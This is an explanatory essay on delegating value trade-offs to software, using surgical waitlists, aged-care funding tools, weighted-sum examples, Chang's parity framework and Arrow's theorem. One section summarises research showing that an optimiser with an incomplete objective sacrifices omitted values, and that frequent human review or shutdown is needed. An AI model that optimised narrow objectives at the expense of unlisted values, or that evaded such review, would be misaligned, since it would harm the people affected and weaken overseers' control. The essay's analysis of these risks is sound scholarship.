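# When Letting Machines Settle Conflicts of Value Becomes an Abdication of Responsibility

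## What it means to hand a conflict of values to a machine

Automated decision-making uses software to make decisions that a person would otherwise have to make, such as whether an applicant gets a loan, which patient has surgery next, or how much help a frail person receives at home. Some of these decisions depend mostly on facts. Others involve a value conflict, where doing better by one thing that matters means doing worse by another. Families, hospitals and governments now leave some such choices to software. Critics say they are abdicating a responsibility, while defenders see ordinary automation that spares people work or distress. The disputed arrangements differ considerably, as examples from a family, a hospital system and a government show.

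Suppose a woman's father lives alone, has fallen twice and wants to stay where he is. She describes the situation to a chatbot and asks what to do. Any answer she gets (sensors in every room, a care home, just a handrail) strikes some balance between his independence and his safety, whether or not the balance is explicit. *AI and Independence* (2026), a study by AARP, the American association for older people, found that monitoring for safety can come to feel more like surveillance than care. *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (2026) simulates nearly the same conversation. One language model plays the adult child and another plays a physician, with instructions to give a clear, concrete recommendation. The physician model receives only a written case description and the dialogue with the child, and the older patient has no part in the exchange.

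Hospitals rank patients because they cannot operate on everyone at once. In Auckland, New Zealand, staff built the Equity Adjustor, a scoring tool for non-urgent surgery. According to *Equity Adjustor Implementation Guidelines* (Khokhar, 2022), it gave each patient points for clinical priority, days on the list, ethnicity (with extra weight for Māori and Pacific patients), deprivation and remoteness. Surgeons who spoke anonymously to the NZ Herald called the tool medically indefensible and wanted to rank patients by sickness, urgency and waiting time, without considering ethnicity. Greg Williams, then interim chief digital officer, had defended the calculation as an attempt to undo inequities that arose before patients reached the hospital. The software produced a score, but the surgeon or clinical service made the final decision, according to Healthify's *Improving equity of surgical waitlists*.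 *Equity adjustor for surgical wait lists stopped* (McBeth, 2024) reports that Health New Zealand, the national health service, stopped using the tool in August 2024, although an independent panel had advised keeping it, under conditions, until something better existed.

In Australia, the government sets how much home care an older person can get. An assessor records the person's circumstances in a digital tool, and algorithms then set a funding level and a priority category. The goal of consistency across the country, on a limited budget, competes here with the goal of matching support to each person's needs. Assessors have no authority to override the result, even if they judge it clinically inappropriate, as EconoTimes reported in *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026).

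### Four tasks inside one decision

Each of these decisions involves four tasks: predicting the facts, choosing the weights, applying the weights to a case, and handling exceptions. A person can keep each task or hand it to a machine separately from the others.

Prediction means estimating what will happen under each option, such as how likely another fall is or how fast a patient on the waiting list will deteriorate. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), describes a police tool that only made predictions. From 2017 the Durham Constabulary in England used software to sort suspects into low, moderate or high risk of reoffending, while officers decided between custody and rehabilitation. Even a very good forecast can leave the conflict unresolved. If the daughter knows that her father has a 30% chance of falling again this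 year, she still has to judge how much a year in his own house is worth.

That depends on weights, the numbers that fix how much each value counts against the others. In Khokhar's worked example, a Māori patient in the most urgent group started with 250 points, then gained 2.2 points a day up to day 9 and 9 points a day from day 10. Anyone living outside the three Auckland-area health districts got a flat 20 points. Medical data alone cannot supply numbers like these. *Wait-times benchmarks for risk-based prioritization in transcatheter aortic valve implantation*, a simulation study of queues for a heart-valve procedure, found that faster access for the neediest patients can conflict with equal opportunities for treatment. Its discussion notes that there is no consensus on which criteria a ranking should include or how much each should count. Khokhar warned that a number of Auckland services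 would probably find no set of scores that met every waiting-time guideline, and he required the clinicians responsible for clinical risk in each service to approve the scores with full understanding of the compromises.

Application is the arithmetic. One patient in Khokhar's sample, Māori and in the second most urgent group, had waited 436 days:

160 + (1.6 × 35) + (7 × 401) + (8/50 × 436) + 20 = 3,112.8

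The terms are the starting score, the first 35 days, the remaining 401 days, the deprivation of the patient's neighbourhood, and remoteness. About nine-tenths of the total comes from the 401 days. The document's stated rationale puts clinical priority first, yet its guide to setting the points lists days waiting as the strongest driver of the scores and clinical priority as the second. The two drivers are not independent, because priority also affects the daily rate. People can choose weights with one ranking in mind and get another when the software applies them, which is a reason to check the results as well as the formulas.

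A hospital can also standardise the categories and leave people to apply them. *They Are Not Going to Be Happy*, an ethnographic study of surgical waiting lists, describes a Dutch academic hospital where doctors had discretion, or room to choose among several permissible decisions, when they assigned urgency scores. Planners then drafted the schedule. The study found that feelings, customary practice and professional autonomy all affected who went first. This discretion makes room for personal care, but it also lets similar patients wait for different lengths of time.

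Exceptions are cases that the people who chose the weights did not foresee. The EDPS gives the example of a welfare system handling a claimant whose declared income conflicts with income records, or whose hardship no document shows. Such a system ought to alert a human operator, but it will do so only if someone has built in a way to hand the case over. The EDPS lists the assumption that handovers happen on their own as a common mistake about oversight. The usual remedy is an override, which lets a person replace the system's result in a particular case. Auckland had one, and Khokhar used it as a source of information. Services were to check how often bookings departed from the scores and whether the departures were appropriate. The booking team had to review its processes if departures were inappropriate, and the points had to be reset if appropriate departures exposed a fault in them. A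 reset was due after six months in any case. After a complaint from a man he calls Mr D, Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman likewise argued in *What if the computer is wrong?* (2025) that agencies must be willing to check automated decisions.

So "the machine decided" can refer to any of the four cases. In Durham, it would mean that software made a forecast and officers relied on it. In Auckland, software did calculations using numbers that clinicians had approved. In Australia, the software does the calculation and the assessor cannot make an exception to the result. The woman who asks a chatbot about her father without saying how much his independence matters to him or to her may be handing over nearly everything, including how much weight each value gets. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people lose control in real conversations with language models, has a category close to her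 case. It rates delegation as moderate when a user repeatedly asks "what should I do", typically three times or more in one conversation, and the model recommends actions instead of helping the user think the decision through. Its list of value-laden topics includes setting priorities among competing values.

People seem to distinguish between delegating work and delegating authority. Participants in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) made separate judgments about how much work an AI agent should do, how closely a person should stay involved, how far the agent should lead, and who should keep authority over consequential decisions. For example, someone can want an agent to do the work and still want to approve it themselves.

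### Delegation and abdication

Delegation means lending authority for a stated purpose while keeping the duty to watch its use and the power to take it back, as legislatures do with their agencies. Abdication means giving up authority one is responsible for and keeping neither that duty nor that power. Declining a decision that was never one's own is therefore not abdication. Caregivers interviewed for *Unremarkable to Remarkable AI Agent* (2025) wanted control over a software assistant for an older relative because they felt ultimately responsible for the relative.

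By these definitions Auckland delegated, because the tool had a stated purpose, clinicians approved and reviewed the points, staff could depart from the scores, and Health New Zealand took the authority back in 2024. Delegation that meets these conditions can still produce poor results, and the independent panel found the evidence of the tool's benefit inconclusive. Taking authority back from a machine does not make the process neutral, however. The panel judged that the older ways of managing waiting lists were also "not neutral", with inequities at every stage. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) raises the general question: relative to what baseline, and for whom, does delegation improve or degrade outcomes?

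Many arrangements fall between the two definitions. A family can keep the power to ignore a chatbot for years and never use it. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) explains a subtler version in organisations, using a distinction from the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole. Formal authority is the official right to decide, while real authority belongs to whoever controls the information and takes the initiative. A system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs between them can acquire real authority while managers still sign the decisions. The managers could in principle take that authority back, but only after noticing they had lost it.

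*Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* (2026) argues that the ethical risk lies in the displacement of human responsibility, not in the autonomy of machines. It draws partly on early automata and the stories of Talos, the bronze guardian of Greek myth, and the Golem of Jewish legend, and finds that they all share limited autonomy, borrowed authority, a way to override, and dependence on human oversight. A reading of myths cannot prove a claim about present-day software, but it does suggest that long before computers, people connected borrowed authority with a way of stopping it.

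### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

Engineers and lawyers use three related phrases to describe a person's place in an automated decision. With a human in the loop, a person must act before the decision takes effect. With a human on the loop, the system acts without waiting for approval, but a person supervises it and can stop or override a decision. With a human out of the loop, nobody takes part in the individual case. In *Human in the Loop!*, the philosopher Ruth Chang illustrates the difference with weapons, describing one arrangement in which a person must initiate the weapon and another in which a person can abort the machine's choice. *Automated decision-making* (2022), a conceptual comparison of the three arrangements, finds that leaving people out works best for some quick decisions.

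Chang also uses "in the loop" more widely than most. She counts a person as in the loop when a learning system infers its goals from that person's behaviour, or when that person enters the weights. A hospital could then have a human in the loop when it designs its ranking system but not when the system ranks a particular patient. Much disagreement about human control arises because people have different stages in mind.

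A person can also be part of the process without being able to override it. The Australian algorithms produce a result only after an assessor has completed the assessment, and the assessor cannot change that result. Conversely, an official may have full power to override the system but accept each output because a machine produced it. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and the EDPS regards a process that runs this way as equivalent to an automated one. Its definition of human oversight therefore requires someone to monitor the system, evaluate its decisions and be able to intervene.

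### Optimising systems and fixed rules

An optimising system scores options against a stated objective, which is a formula or goal, and picks the one that scores best. *e-Health Strategy for Surgical Prioritization* proposes such a system for surgery. Its objective combines clinical risk, economic value or cost recovery, patient satisfaction, social vulnerability and the cost of delay, each with a weight. Clinical experts supplied weights, and the researchers also tuned them by running simulations, so software helped choose the weights as well as apply them. Whoever included cost recovery made a value judgment before any simulation ran. An optimising system can also leave the choice to a person by showing them the Pareto frontier, the set of options where doing better on one value means doing worse on another.

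A fixed-rule system applies conditions and point tables that people wrote beforehand, without searching for a best outcome. The Australian home-care tool is a system of this kind. HelloCare (2025), an aged-care news site, reported that the health department insists the classification algorithm, which assigns one of eight funding levels, is a rule-based process and not artificial intelligence. The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged Care Single Assessment System* also calls it a rules-based algorithm. The Equity Adjustor is a borderline case. Staff booked the highest scores first, which looks like optimising, but the software only added up points from a table and never compared whole schedules to find the best one, so it counts here as a fixed-rule system. A chatbot fits neither description well. Its developers trained it by optimisation, but nobody gave it a stated objective for the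 father's case, and no table determines its answer.

The worry about abdication applies to both kinds of system. A rule that awards 20 points for remoteness fixes how much remoteness counts just as firmly as a weight in an objective does, and in either case the patient is subject to a balance that someone chose earlier for a whole population. The EDPS accordingly treats systems with and without AI as automated decision-making. Fixed rules have the advantage that people can read them if the owner publishes them, but this advantage is easily lost. The Commonwealth Ombudsman said that, without more transparency, the rule-based Australian assessment tool was a "technological black box".

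### Three views

Writers disagree about whether monitoring a machine and being able to revoke its authority is enough to make handing it a value conflict legitimate. One view, defended by Chang, is that a person must settle hard choices, in which neither option is better and the two are not equally good. Another is that people with the authority to set the trade-off may do so and let a machine apply it, provided they remain accountable for the result and can change the terms. A third is that people may sometimes hand over the choice itself, because making it would burden them with work or distress they have good reason to avoid.

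## How an optimising system settles a conflict of values

An optimising system cannot trade independence against safety until someone has expressed both as numbers. It then usually computes a weighted sum for each option, multiplying the option's score on each value by that value's weight and adding the results, and picks the option with the highest total. In *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025), the philosopher Kangyu Wang gives the example of self-driving cars. Their planning software constantly compares possible paths by combining safety, comfort, progress, lane-centring and energy use into a single number for each path. Engineers tune the weights by running test scenarios. According to Wang, nobody claims that the resulting weights are a defensible ethical judgment about how to distribute risk.

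### A worked example

Suppose the woman whose father has fallen twice has three options. She scores each from 0 to 10 on his independence and on his safety. The numbers here are invented.

| Option | Independence | Safety |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stay at home | 9 | 4 |
| Care home B | 3 | 9 |
| Care home C | 2 | 8 |

Care home B beats C on both values, so anyone who cares only about these two things can cross C off. Economists say that B dominates C. Neither staying at home nor care home B dominates the other, so together they make up the Pareto frontier. A system that stops here is useful because it removes a bad option without anyone having to decide how much independence is worth, but it leaves the daughter with her original conflict. Wang describes researchers who removed the dominated rules for allocating donor livers and left policymakers to choose among the rest.

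To get a single answer she needs weights. Let w be the weight on independence and 1 − w the weight on safety. The totals are then:

Home: 9w + 4(1 − w) = 4 + 5w

Care home B: 3w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 6w

The totals are equal when w = 5/11, or about 0.45. The system picks home above that figure and B below it. At w = 0.5 home wins by 6.5 to 6.0, while at w = 0.4 B wins by 6.6 to 6.0. Nobody can measure w, yet lowering it by 0.1 is enough to move the father out of his house, and the arithmetic is correct both times. The tipping point also depends on the scores, and would have been 0.4 if the daughter had given home a 5 for safety instead of a 4.

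The formula itself also contains a value judgment. Suppose the family finds a sheltered flat that scores 5 on independence and 6 on safety. Neither home nor B dominates it, so it belongs on the frontier. Its total is 6 − w, which never exceeds 6, while the better of home and B always scores at least 6.27, so the system would not pick the flat for any choice of w. Yet a family could reasonably prefer a middling result on both values to a bad result on one. A rule that compared only each option's worst score would pick the flat, with 5 against 4 for home and 3 for B. Anyone who chooses a weighted sum therefore assumes that gains on one value make up for losses on the other at a constant rate, however low the other has fallen.

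### Values left out of the objective

The daughter's table leaves out her own interests. She will do much of the caring if her father stays at home, so suppose we add her freedom from caring as a third value, scoring 2 if he stays and 8 if he moves to B. With equal weights on all three values, home gets 5.0 and B gets 6.67, so B now ranks above home.

Leaving a value out has the same effect as giving it a weight of zero. In this example, the omission matters even if her freedom deserves only a small weight. If independence and safety split the remaining weight equally, a weight of 1/13 (just under 8%) on her freedom gives the two options equal scores, and any larger weight favours B. Leaving a value out can also eliminate an option too early. If care home C is close to her house and scores 9 on her freedom, B no longer dominates it, and the family was wrong to cross it off.

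Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, studied how much damage an omission can do if a machine keeps optimising. In their model a person cares about L attributes of the world, but the machine's objective mentions only J of them, where J is less than L. The result depends on several conditions:

- The person's utility (how good the state of the world is for them) is continuous and rises with every attribute.
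- Resources are limited. A state of the world s is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is continuous and also rises with every attribute, so that more of one thing eventually means less of another.
- The machine's objective is continuous and rises with every attribute it mentions, and the machine eventually pushes it as high as the limits allow.
- For every level of utility u, the set of feasible states with utility of at least u is compact. Loosely, this means that if the world changes far enough in any direction, the result is either impossible or worse than u.

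Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that for any level of utility, however low, optimising the incomplete objective will eventually bring the person's utility to or below that level if an omitted attribute can fall far enough. They also proved a converse, that if the compactness condition fails, there is some way to optimise some incomplete objective without the guaranteed loss.

An attribute left out of the objective adds nothing to the machine's score, so the machine can score higher by giving up any amount of it for a little more of something the objective includes. If the process settles, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. One example is a system that recommends content online. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but they put only the first two into the objective. Diversity is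 costly to measure, and well-being is extremely hard to measure. Overall utility rises at first, levels off, and then falls, so a short trial could look like a success.

The theorem does not apply to every decision method that leaves out a value. A single choice among three fixed options cannot reduce the daughter's freedom without limit. The model better fits software that reassigns care tasks every week and keeps finding that taking a little more of her time makes her father a little safer. A points table like Auckland's does not search for improvements, so the theorem does not cover it, although the people who write the table can still forget something important.

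Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also examined two remedies. In the first, the machine must leave the omitted attributes unchanged. Every gain in a suitable objective is then a real gain for the person, but the designers have to protect a large set of attributes that they may not be able to list. In the second, a person returns at regular intervals and can keep the objective, change it or switch the machine off. Regular visits alone do not guarantee a benefit. If the machine might destroy a great deal of one thing for a tiny gain in another, the only safe policy is to switch it off immediately.

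The guarantee of improvement needs stronger assumptions. The machine must not waste resources, the person must put into the objective whatever they care about most in the current situation, and the machine must change the world slowly relative to how often the person visits. This gives some mathematical support to the idea that delegation requires watching the machine and being able to take authority back. It also suggests that the watching must be frequent, because a yearly review of a system that adjusts itself every week may come too late.

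### Choices with no correct weight

For some choices, there may be no right weights for the daughter to find, even if she lists every value. The standard example comes from Jean-Paul Sartre, whose student had to choose between joining the Free French to fight the Nazis and staying with his elderly mother. Wang points out that the choice would probably still be hard if the student could predict exactly how much he would contribute to the war and how miserable his mother would be without him. More facts would not tell him how much weight to give each.

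Philosophers call the two options in a hard choice like this one incommensurable. They distinguish incommensurability from a tie by means of a small improvement test:

1. The student finds neither fighting nor staying better.
2. If the two were equally good, any improvement to fighting would make it the better option.
3. He learns that he could contribute slightly more to the fight than he had thought, which makes fighting better than it was before.
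4. He still does not find fighting better than staying, so the two were not equally good.

According to *Incommensurable Values*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, R. Duncan Luce published a version of the test about preferences in 1958 and credited it to Howard Raiffa. Joseph Raz later applied the argument to a choice between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence* (Goodman, 2021) repeats a more trivial example of Chang's, in which a diner has tasted both apple pie and lemon sorbet and finds neither tastier. Whipped cream improves the pie, but the diner may still not prefer the improved pie to the sorbet. The example is meant to rule out ignorance as the explanation for the lack of preference, since the diner knows exactly how each dessert tastes.

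Not everyone accepts that conclusion. Some philosophers think one option is better but people cannot tell which. Others, including John Broome, think "better" has borderline cases, as "bald" does, so it may be indeterminate which option is better. Chang thinks such options are comparable in a fourth way, which she calls being on a par, and that a person can settle the choice by committing to one of them.

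This dispute affects what software could achieve. If hard choices are only a matter of ignorance, there is a true value of w for the father's case, and better research might get closer to it. On the other accounts, no amount of data would determine a single number. The small improvement test isn't enough by itself to show which explanation is right, because a person who is merely unsure which option is better could also remain unsure after a small improvement.

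### Why the usual methods miss a hard choice

In the 2026 version of the paper, Wang argues that current AI agents have two problems with hard choices. The Identification Problem is that they cannot distinguish a hard choice from a tie or a clear preference. The Resolution Problem is that, even if they could, they would probably be unable to form a preference through deliberation, as people sometimes do.

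In a weighted sum, one option's total can only be higher than, lower than or equal to another's. The closest this comes to a hard choice is a tie. At w = 5/11, care homes A and B both score 6.27. If B then hires more night staff and its safety score goes from 9 to 9.5, its total rises to 6.55 and it wins. If the choice had been hard, that small improvement might well have left it unsettled.

The Pareto frontier includes easy choices as well as hard ones. It still looks more promising, because home and B are both on it before and after the improvement. But a care home D that scored 9.1 on safety and 0 on independence would also be on it, since nothing else is as safe, and few families would agonise between D and B. Wang's example is a choice between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake, where each option is better in one respect and nobody needs to deliberate. Two options that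 a person considers exactly equal can also both be on the frontier.

Engineers can also measure how uncertain the system is using entropy, which is high when the system spreads its probabilities evenly over the options. With two options, a 50/50 split gives one bit, the maximum, and a 10/90 split gives about 0.47. But a system could be at 50/50 because it has too little data about falls, because the options are equally good, or because the choice is hard, and entropy alone doesn't show which situation the family is in. More data would help if the system lacked data, and a coin toss would be fine for a tie, but neither would help much with a hard choice about a parent.

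Wang thinks this failure has three practical consequences. Designers who believe that fairness and efficiency have no precise exchange rate cannot express that belief in a system that requires one. People may also distrust an agent that never finds anything hard, much as they would distrust a student who left his mother without hesitation. And a system that learns values from people's choices can misinterpret those choices. If the daughter picks B, she may have preferred it all along, picked it arbitrarily, or formed a preference after long thought, but the record of her choice is the same in each case.

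*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) similarly objects that researchers collecting preference data often force people to choose between alternatives they cannot compare. The same person may then pick x on one occasion and y on another, which appears to violate the usual rules of rational preference.

This may not matter much if both options are acceptable. The economist Amartya Sen distinguished optimising, which requires an option at least as good as every other, from maximising, which requires only that no other option is better. By the maximising standard, the daughter can justify either home or B, and a system that picks one of them has not picked wrongly.

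Fixed weights even have an advantage when choices come in a series. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who chooses a musical career over a legal one, then switches to a slightly worse legal career than the one she turned down, then to a slightly worse musical career than the one she left, and so on. Each step seems permissible, but she ends up worse off. A system with constant weights and scores would never move to an option with a lower total.

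This reply is fairly convincing for small choices. Wang agrees that it is fine to pick arbitrarily between a holiday in Lisbon and one in Barcelona, and that people have long used ordinary software that cannot identify hard choices and haven't seemed to mind. The reply is weaker where it matters that the people affected have thought about the decision. It also doesn't account for how the result looks to the person who receives it. A daughter who sees "home 6.5, care home B 6.0" could easily believe that the software has found the better option, even though a slightly different w would have reversed the order.

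### Several weightings that must agree

Wang's proposed remedy for the Identification Problem starts from a model by Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, in which two options are incommensurable when it is permissible to prefer either one. The agent would contain several weighted sums instead of one, each with slightly different but permissible weights. It would prefer an option if every sum ranked it highest, and treat the choice as hard if the rankings differed. Machine-learning engineers call such a group of models an ensemble, but they normally combine the models' outputs by voting, while Wang requires unanimity.

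Suppose that the daughter considers both 0.4 and 0.6 reasonable weights for her father's independence.

| Option | Total at w = 0.4 | Total at w = 0.6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stay at home | 6.0 | 7.0 |
| Care home B | 6.6 | 5.4 |
| Care home B with safety raised to 9.5 | 6.9 | 5.6 |

B wins when independence has a weight of 0.4, and home wins when it has a weight of 0.6, so the agent would report a hard choice. The extra night staff do not change this, which is the result the small improvement test checks for. A large improvement can still settle the choice. If B let residents keep their own routines and its independence score rose from 3 to 6, with safety still at 9, it would win by 7.8 to 6.0 at the lower weight and by 7.2 to 7.0 at the higher one.

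Under the proposal, someone still has to make a value judgment about which weights are permissible. If the daughter had allowed only 0.5 and 0.6, both sums would have favoured home and the agent would not have reported a hard choice. If she had allowed every weight from 0 to 1, it would have reported a hard choice whenever two options were on the frontier, including the easy choice between B and D. The proposal also has difficulty with ties. When more than one weight is permissible, two options can tie on every sum only if they have the same score on each value. The agent would therefore report a hard choice between two quite different options even if the daughter considered them exactly equal.

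Wang presents the ensemble as a conceptual proposal and has not tested it in practice. It would probably be slower and more expensive than a single weighted sum, which is a serious drawback for a car but hardly matters for a decision about a care home.

After a hard choice has been identified, someone still has to settle it. For Wang, resolving a hard choice means forming a preference where there was none, through deliberation and without learning any new facts. Tossing a coin selects an option but does not resolve the choice in this sense. A student who reflects and decides to fight has reconsidered what he cares about and, to some degree, changed who he is.

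Wang argues that no known technology lets an AI agent revise its objectives in a comparable way. Some experimental systems modify their own goals to a limited extent, but they follow higher-level procedures that people designed for human purposes. Wang relies on expert opinion for this claim and acknowledges that it is hard to prove no such technology exists.

It is also unclear whether anyone should want such a machine. A machine that could rewrite its objectives might pursue goals its owners reject, and its decisions might become even harder to explain. The alternatives are to hand hard choices back to a person or to let the machine pick at random. Wang does not think a person can always take over, since a self-driving car that returned every hard choice to its driver would be useless and probably dangerous. The father's case does not involve the time pressure of driving.

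### Language models

The chatbot that the daughter consults does not calculate 4 + 5w. Wang accepts that the argument about optimising systems may not apply directly to language models, because they generate text by predicting what comes next rather than comparing real options on a stated objective. If asked about the father, a good model may well reply that the choice is hard and explain what he would lose with each option. Wang does not count this as identifying a hard choice, because the model may only be reproducing the way people talk about such decisions.

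Developers could in principle train a model to predict which choices people find incommensurable, but Wang doubts that this is practical. Existing data rarely distinguish incommensurability from indifference or uncertainty, and most people who supplied new data would not know the difference. Wang also notes that when developers reward a model during training both for accurate answers and for meeting ethical goals, they combine those rewards with the same kind of weighted objective. The chatbot may therefore have weights from its training even though nobody chose any for this family.

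More recent evidence points to a related weakness. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, gave models problems about preferences, some of which had no determined answer because information was missing or no solution existed. State-of-the-art models systematically failed to distinguish these from problems with a determined answer, even when they only had to verify an answer. Missing information is not the same as incommensurability, so the finding does not confirm Wang's claim. But it gives the daughter a reason to be careful with a confident recommendation, since she may not have told the chatbot enough to support one.

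She also needs less in practice than Wang's standard requires. A chatbot that reliably told her "this depends on how much his independence matters to you both" would help her whether or not it had truly identified a hard choice.

### Several people with different rankings

So far the daughter has supplied all the scores and weights. Suppose her father and brother also have a say. Her father could stay at home, move to care home B, or move in with her. He ranks home first, then B, then her house, because he does not want to be a burden. She ranks B first, then her house, then home. Her brother, who worries about fees, ranks her house first, then home, then B.

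The family votes on the options two at a time. Home beats B by two votes to one, B beats the daughter's house by two to one, and the daughter's house beats home by two to one. The results form a cycle, so no option wins overall, even though each person's ranking is coherent.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the difficulty is not peculiar to this way of voting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out five conditions that one might want a method for combining rankings to meet:

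- It works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- It always produces a ranking from better to worse, perhaps with ties, and never a circle.
- If everyone strictly prefers one option to another, so does the combined ranking.
- There is no person whose strict preferences always prevail, whatever the others want.
- The combined ranking of any two options depends only on how people rank those two.

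Arrow proved that, with more than two options, no method of combining rankings meets all five conditions. His theorem applies to families, committees and electorates as much as to software, so it gives no reason to prefer a human procedure to an automated one. But a developer who promises to combine everyone's rankings fairly has to give up at least one condition or use more information than rankings contain.

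One way out is to stop requiring a method that works for every combination of rankings. Suppose the father overcomes his worry about being a burden and ranks home first, his daughter's house second and the care home last. The options can now be placed on a single line, from home through the daughter's house to the care home, so that each person likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. With an odd number of voters, majority voting on preferences like these always gives a ranking, and here the daughter's house wins. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites evidence that deliberation sometimes brings people's preferences closer to this pattern. A family that sends its rankings straight to a computer could miss a conversation that would have helped.

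Another way out is to collect grades instead of rankings. Suppose the family members keep their original rankings but also grade each option.

| Option | Father | Daughter | Brother | Middle grade |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stay at home | excellent | poor | acceptable | acceptable |
| Care home B | acceptable | excellent | poor | acceptable |
| Daughter's house | poor | good | excellent | good |

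The daughter's house has the highest middle grade, and there is no circle. This method meets all five conditions when they are restated for grades. But it depends on the three of them meaning roughly the same thing by "good". If their standards may be very different, a result similar to Arrow's applies again.

A system could also add up how strongly each person feels. That requires numbers that are comparable between people, so that one point of the father's distress at leaving home offsets one point of the daughter's exhaustion. Arrow thought adding one person's utility to another's made no sense, so he worked only with rankings. The daughter's first table relied on a similar assumption about values, because its weighted sum works only if she can say how many points of safety make up for a lost point of independence.

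## The view that a person must decide hard choices

A system that reports "home 6.5, care home B 6.0" has ranked the father's options even if no weights are correct for his case. Some philosophers think that only a person can properly settle such a choice. Ruth Chang has developed a detailed argument for this view, but she opposes a ban on machines that substitute for human decision-making. She doubts that any government could enforce one, and such machines are already in use. Banks, for example, have used algorithms for years to decide who qualifies for a mortgage. Chang would let machines keep making choices for people but have them hand back the hard ones.

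### Parity and commitment

In *Hard Choices* (2017), Chang argues that the lack of a common unit for measuring the options is not what makes a choice hard. No unit measures both a slice of apple pie and a lifetime achievement, yet the achievement clearly contributes more to a good life. She also denies that the options in a hard choice are impossible to compare. If they were, people could not use reason to choose between them, but people do deliberate about careers and places to live, and sometimes conclude that they have most reason to pick one.

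Her own explanation is that the options are on a par. She asks whether the difference in value between them favours one option, and whether it is greater than zero.

| Relation | Favours one option? | Greater than zero? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One is better | yes | yes |
| Equally good | no | no |
| On a par | no | yes |

Staying at home and moving to care home B offer the father such different things that they are unlikely to be equal in value, but it may still be that neither is better. Parity also differs from a tie in that plain pie and pie with cream can both be on a par with sorbet but not with each other.

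The argument from parity to a human decision has five steps:

1. The options are on a par, so the reasons a person already has do not settle the choice.
2. The way the options relate does not justify tossing a coin either.
3. The person can create a new reason by committing to something that one option offers.
4. That reason exists only if someone actually makes the commitment.
5. A machine that makes choices for people should therefore recognise a hard choice and hand it over.

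Step 2 relies on Chang's distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic reasons for tossing a coin. She calls a toss intrinsically permissible when the relation between the options justifies it, as it does when they are equally good. She thinks the same holds under uncertainty, incomparability and vagueness, but never when options are on a par. Even then, a person may have an extrinsic reason to toss a coin, such as being in a hurry. Her examples include foster placements and prison sentences, where a coin toss would be shocking. But the toss might shock people because so much is at stake, or because officials owe the child or the defendant an explanation. Chang also counts choosing between pie and sorbet as a hard choice, and tossing a coin there seems harmless. So the examples don't show that parity itself rules out a coin toss.

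Step 3 depends on a theory about where reasons come from. Some come from facts outside the person, such as the risk of another fall. Others, Chang argues, come from the person's own will. Someone choosing a career can commit herself to the intellectual excitement of philosophy and thereby give herself most reason to become a philosopher. Unlike a promise, this commitment doesn't need anyone else's acceptance, and she can later withdraw it. In *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?* (2023), Kozlovski compares people making most decisions to detectives looking for the best answer, and people making hard choices to authors.

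Chang's theory also gives a reason to doubt that a person must decide hard choices. A person can drift, which means choosing an option without standing behind it, perhaps because it is the easiest or will please her parents. Chang considers drifting as rational as committing. A tired daughter who accepts the chatbot's suggestion appears to be drifting, so Chang cannot call her irrational. In *Ruth Chang*, a 2026 interview in the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, Chang said of drifting, "But that would be a shame." She compared relying on AI to letting one's parents choose one's career, city and spouse. None of their choices need be bad, but a person who follows them all gives up some of her agency. This is a good reason to leave people the chance to commit, but it doesn't oblige them to take it.

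The argument must also specify who should commit. For Chang, a person makes a commitment alone. The daughter can commit to being the kind of daughter who accepts some worry for the sake of her father's freedom, but she cannot make his commitments for him. If he is able to decide, giving the choice to her instead of a chatbot still gives it to the wrong person.

### The Parity Framework

In the workshop draft *Aligning AI with Human Values*, Chang (2025) turns the argument into a design proposal. She thinks a system built to guide choices currently has three good outputs: choose A, choose B, or toss a coin. Her Parity Framework adds a fourth, that the choice is hard.

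In her example, a firm's hiring software finds two leading candidates. Arun is highly productive but poor at solving problems and not much of a team player, while Bing is less productive but creative and good with colleagues. The software rates them as on a par, and the hiring committee reviews them. If the committee commits the firm to productivity, the software raises the weight of productivity just enough to put Arun ahead, then uses the new weight for later candidates.

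One version of the design would give each value a range of weights. If it allowed any weight from 0.4 to 0.6 on the father's independence, the system would report a hard choice, as Wang's ensemble did. If he and his daughter then commit to his independence, the smallest change that makes home win throughout the range is to raise the minimum weight to just above 5/11, where home and B tie. They may still have to decide again later. If another fall cuts home's safety score from 4 to 3, the tie moves to 0.5, which is inside the new range, and the system reports a hard choice again.

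Chang insists that the commitment must be real. Suppose the committee falsely tells the software that it has committed to productivity. The choice between two later applicants, Charlie and Delicia, would be hard by the committee's actual values, but the software ranks Charlie first because he is slightly more productive. The software also reports a hard choice between Ebo and Frances because of her small advantage in productivity, though the committee would see at once that Ebo is better. Chang thinks similar errors would follow if a machine perfectly predicted what people would commit to and acted on the prediction without waiting for them to commit. If the committee merely drifts towards Arun, the software should record that the committee chose him but still treat the pair as a hard choice.

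The argument against prediction will persuade only people who accept step 3. If commitments create reasons, a prediction leaves out what makes the choice right. If commitments only reveal preferences people already had, an accurate prediction would serve just as well.

Even a genuine commitment can cause problems when the software makes decisions about the public. Charlie now beats Delicia without anyone looking at their files, but the committee would have reviewed them if they had applied before Arun and Bing. Chang accepts that results depend on the order of cases, because human values evolve as people make commitments. She also argues that differences between decision-makers are not always errors, since several foster homes may be on a par for the same child. A firm can probably accept this, but patients on a waiting list could reasonably object if their position depended on which earlier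 case had prompted a commitment, unless the hospital announced the change and applied it to everyone still waiting.

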